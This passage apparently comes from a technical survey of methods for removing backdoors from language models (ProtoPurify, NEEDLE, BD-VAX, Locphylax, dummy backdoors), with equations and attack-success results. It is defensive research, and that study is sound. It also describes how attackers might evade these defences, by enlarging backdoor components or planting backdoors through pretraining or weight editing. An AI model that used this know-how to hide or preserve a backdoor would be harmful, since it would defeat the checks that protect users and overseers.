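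For a new suspect, the defender picks the prototype whose direction is closest to θ_suspect − θ_base. They then split the change in each weight matrix into simple components and compare each component with the prototype's matrix P:

```
ΔW  = Σ λ_i · a_i b_iᵀ
c_i = |a_iᵀ P b_i|
```

where λ_i is the size of component i. If c_i is more than a set number of standard deviations above the mean, the defender shrinks λ_i by 90% to 100%. This is the same kind of threshold as BNP's. Early layers, where the suspect's changes hardly resemble the prototype, stay as they are.

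Unlike BD-VAX, this method works on the suspect model's real changes, which include the unknown backdoor. It uses the prototype only to choose which changes to undo. But the defender needs a base model without the backdoor.

The backdoor differences in the pool, from four attacks and five kinds of trigger placement, resembled one another more than they resembled clean fine-tuning. Backdoored models also tended to match the prototype more closely. In MLP matrices, c_i averaged 0.40 after clean fine-tuning, 0.51 after the CBA attack and 2.05 after BadEdit, which edits the weights. In attention matrices, CBA made almost no difference (0.561 and 0.565), which fits Li and Kim's finding that MLPs carry the association. Subtracting the clean model is essential, since the ASR on SST-2 was 4% to 16% with this step but stayed between 46% and 74% without it.

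*Plato's Form* describes the remaining ASR as below 10%, but 24 of its 40 classification results are above that, and the highest is 33.1%. Clean accuracy usually fell by a few points, and by 9.6 points in the worst case. Purifying models that had no backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on one dataset and 2.6 on another. Few other papers on purifying language models report this baseline loss.

They also tested an attacker who anticipates the defense by enlarging the backdoor's components. With components enlarged by 20%, the average attack success rate after purification was 8.6% on one dataset and 11.1% on another. Enlarging them by 50% reduced accuracy to 48.3%, which would expose the attacker.

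### Removing a backdoor when the trigger is known

If a defender already has the trigger, perhaps from a search like Khilar's, the simplest response is to insert it into ordinary prompts and fine-tune the model to answer them normally, as the dummy method does with its own trigger. NEEDLE, by Kim and colleagues, instead edits the weights without training.

The defender runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger and averages the activations over the response tokens. If μ_t and μ_o are the averages for triggered and ordinary prompts at one layer, the backdoor direction is

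```
δ = μ_t − μ_o
b = δ − (μ_oᵀδ / ‖μ_o‖²) · μ_o,   rescaled to length 1
```

The second line removes the component of δ along the ordinary average. Every prompt on the poisoned side contains the trigger, so the factor ρ that dilutes the shift in batch norm's stored mean is 1 here. The direction also covers all features, so it can capture a shift that many features share.

A simple edit is to stop every layer from writing along b. Kim and colleagues found that this made a backdoored Qwen3-4B model more likely to answer harmful requests, even though its backdoor only produced insults. The backdoor direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse. Most of that overlap lies outside the strongest refusal direction, so preserving only that direction isn't enough to preserve refusal.

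NEEDLE therefore preserves four refusal directions, which it finds by comparing activations for refused and answered harmful requests. Let R be the matrix with these directions as columns, and W a matrix through which a layer writes its output. The edit is

```
u  = b − R Rᵀ b
W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²
```

The vector u is the part of b orthogonal to the refusal directions. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², the new matrix satisfies bᵀW′ = 0, so its output has no component along b. Since Rᵀu = 0, it also satisfies RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so its output along the refusal directions stays the same.

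Suppose a model has two features, a refusal direction (1, 0) and a backdoor direction (0.6, 0.8). If a layer writes (1, 1), the backdoor component of that output is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

| Edit | Output | Backdoor component | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Remove b only | (0.16, −0.12) | 0 | 0.16 |
| NEEDLE | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 1 |

Preserving refusal requires a larger change elsewhere, and that change grows as b overlaps more with the refusal directions. If b lay entirely in the span of the refusal directions, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

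Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit changes the inputs to later layers, so after each one they recompute the activations and adjust the MLP's output matrix to correct any drift along the refusal directions. NEEDLE had the lowest mean ASR of the defenses they compared, including 0% on code injection. It also had the lowest KL divergence, a measure here of how much the edit changes the model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts, and it had little effect on capability or safety.

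NEEDLE relies on other methods to find the trigger, which is the hard part. An incomplete trigger could also give a poor direction, because a single word from the full phrase may not activate the backdoor.

### How similar the planted and unknown backdoors must be

The methods that plant a backdoor work quite well even when the planted trigger differs from the real one. In the dummy experiments, planting a single-word trigger removed backdoors triggered by a style or a sentence structure, and planting a sentence-structure trigger removed backdoors with the other trigger types. Planting a Bible-style trigger worked too, but that is a weaker test, because harmful requests in that style already got past the models' refusals 72% to 86% of the time. BD-VAX channels chosen for single-word triggers also reduced the ASR of a three-phrase trigger from 60% to 5%. The other attacks in that test provide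 little evidence, because their ASR was at most 14% to begin with.

A difference in the backdoors' objectives matters much more. Li and Kim reset the channels they had found with planted insult backdoors in a model whose backdoor caused refusals. The ASR fell only from 98.84% to 84.26%, whereas it fell to 7.54% when the planted backdoors also caused refusals. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* reports a similar failure. Planting and removing an insult backdoor changed the ASR of a harmful-compliance backdoor as follows.

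| Model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.80 | 61.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.83 | 48.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.83 | 83.84 |

So BD-VAX's good results depend on planting the right kind of behaviour, although Li and Kim describe the method as needing no prior knowledge. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* states this dependence as an assumption and suggests planting several backdoors with different objectives. That could cover obvious objectives, such as insults and refusals, but no list would be complete because a language model can produce any text.

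Two results seem to contradict this. Locphylax trains its planted triggers to produce "What can I say", whatever the unknown backdoor does. Yet it left an ASR of at most 8.25% on backdoors that attackers had planted through RLHF or weight editing to cause harmful compliance or wrong news categories. One possible reason is that its defender has clean data from the attacked task, so the planted triggers appear in the same kind of prompt as the unknown one. In the failed dummy test, the planted trigger appeared in harmless prompts and the unknown one in harmful prompts. Matching the prompts may therefore matter more than matching the responses, but none of these experiments varied the two separately.

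ProtoPurify's prototypes from classification tasks also worked on chat models, where they reduced the attack success rate from 60–100% to 6–9%. But ProtoPurify starts from the suspect model's real changes, and shrinking some components of those changes might weaken a backdoor even if the prototype were a poor guide to which ones to shrink. Shrinking the same number of components, chosen without a prototype, would be a useful control.

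The training stage is the least tested difference. In most experiments, both the attacker and the defender used fine-tuning. Locphylax also worked on backdoors from RLHF and weight editing, and ProtoPurify left an ASR of 4% to 15% on edited models, but none of these tests included a backdoor from pretraining. In Gaperon, which learned its trigger in pretraining, the trigger's signal ran through attention heads in early layers, whereas BD-VAX resets only MLP channels in Llama models. A defender who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning might therefore target the wrong parts of a model whose original backdoor came from pretraining.

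An attacker could also try to break the similarity, for example by training a backdoor whose activation changes differ from those of common backdoors. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* mentions this possibility but doesn't test it.

"Reference-free", as Li and Kim use it, means only that the defender needs no clean model. All five methods still use clean data.

| Method | Backdoors planted | Clean data | Clean model | What the defender must know |
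|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD-VAX | Six pairs, from the suspect | 500 examples per pair, then 200 | No | The objective, for good results |
| Dummy backdoor | One, in the suspect | Prompts with correct answers or refusals | No | The objective |
| Locphylax | Two, in the suspect | Examples from the attacked task | No | The task, in order to have that data |
| ProtoPurify | A reusable pool, in the base | Public datasets | The base | Which base the suspect came from |
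| NEEDLE | None | Ordinary prompts, and harmful ones with refusals and answers | No | The trigger |
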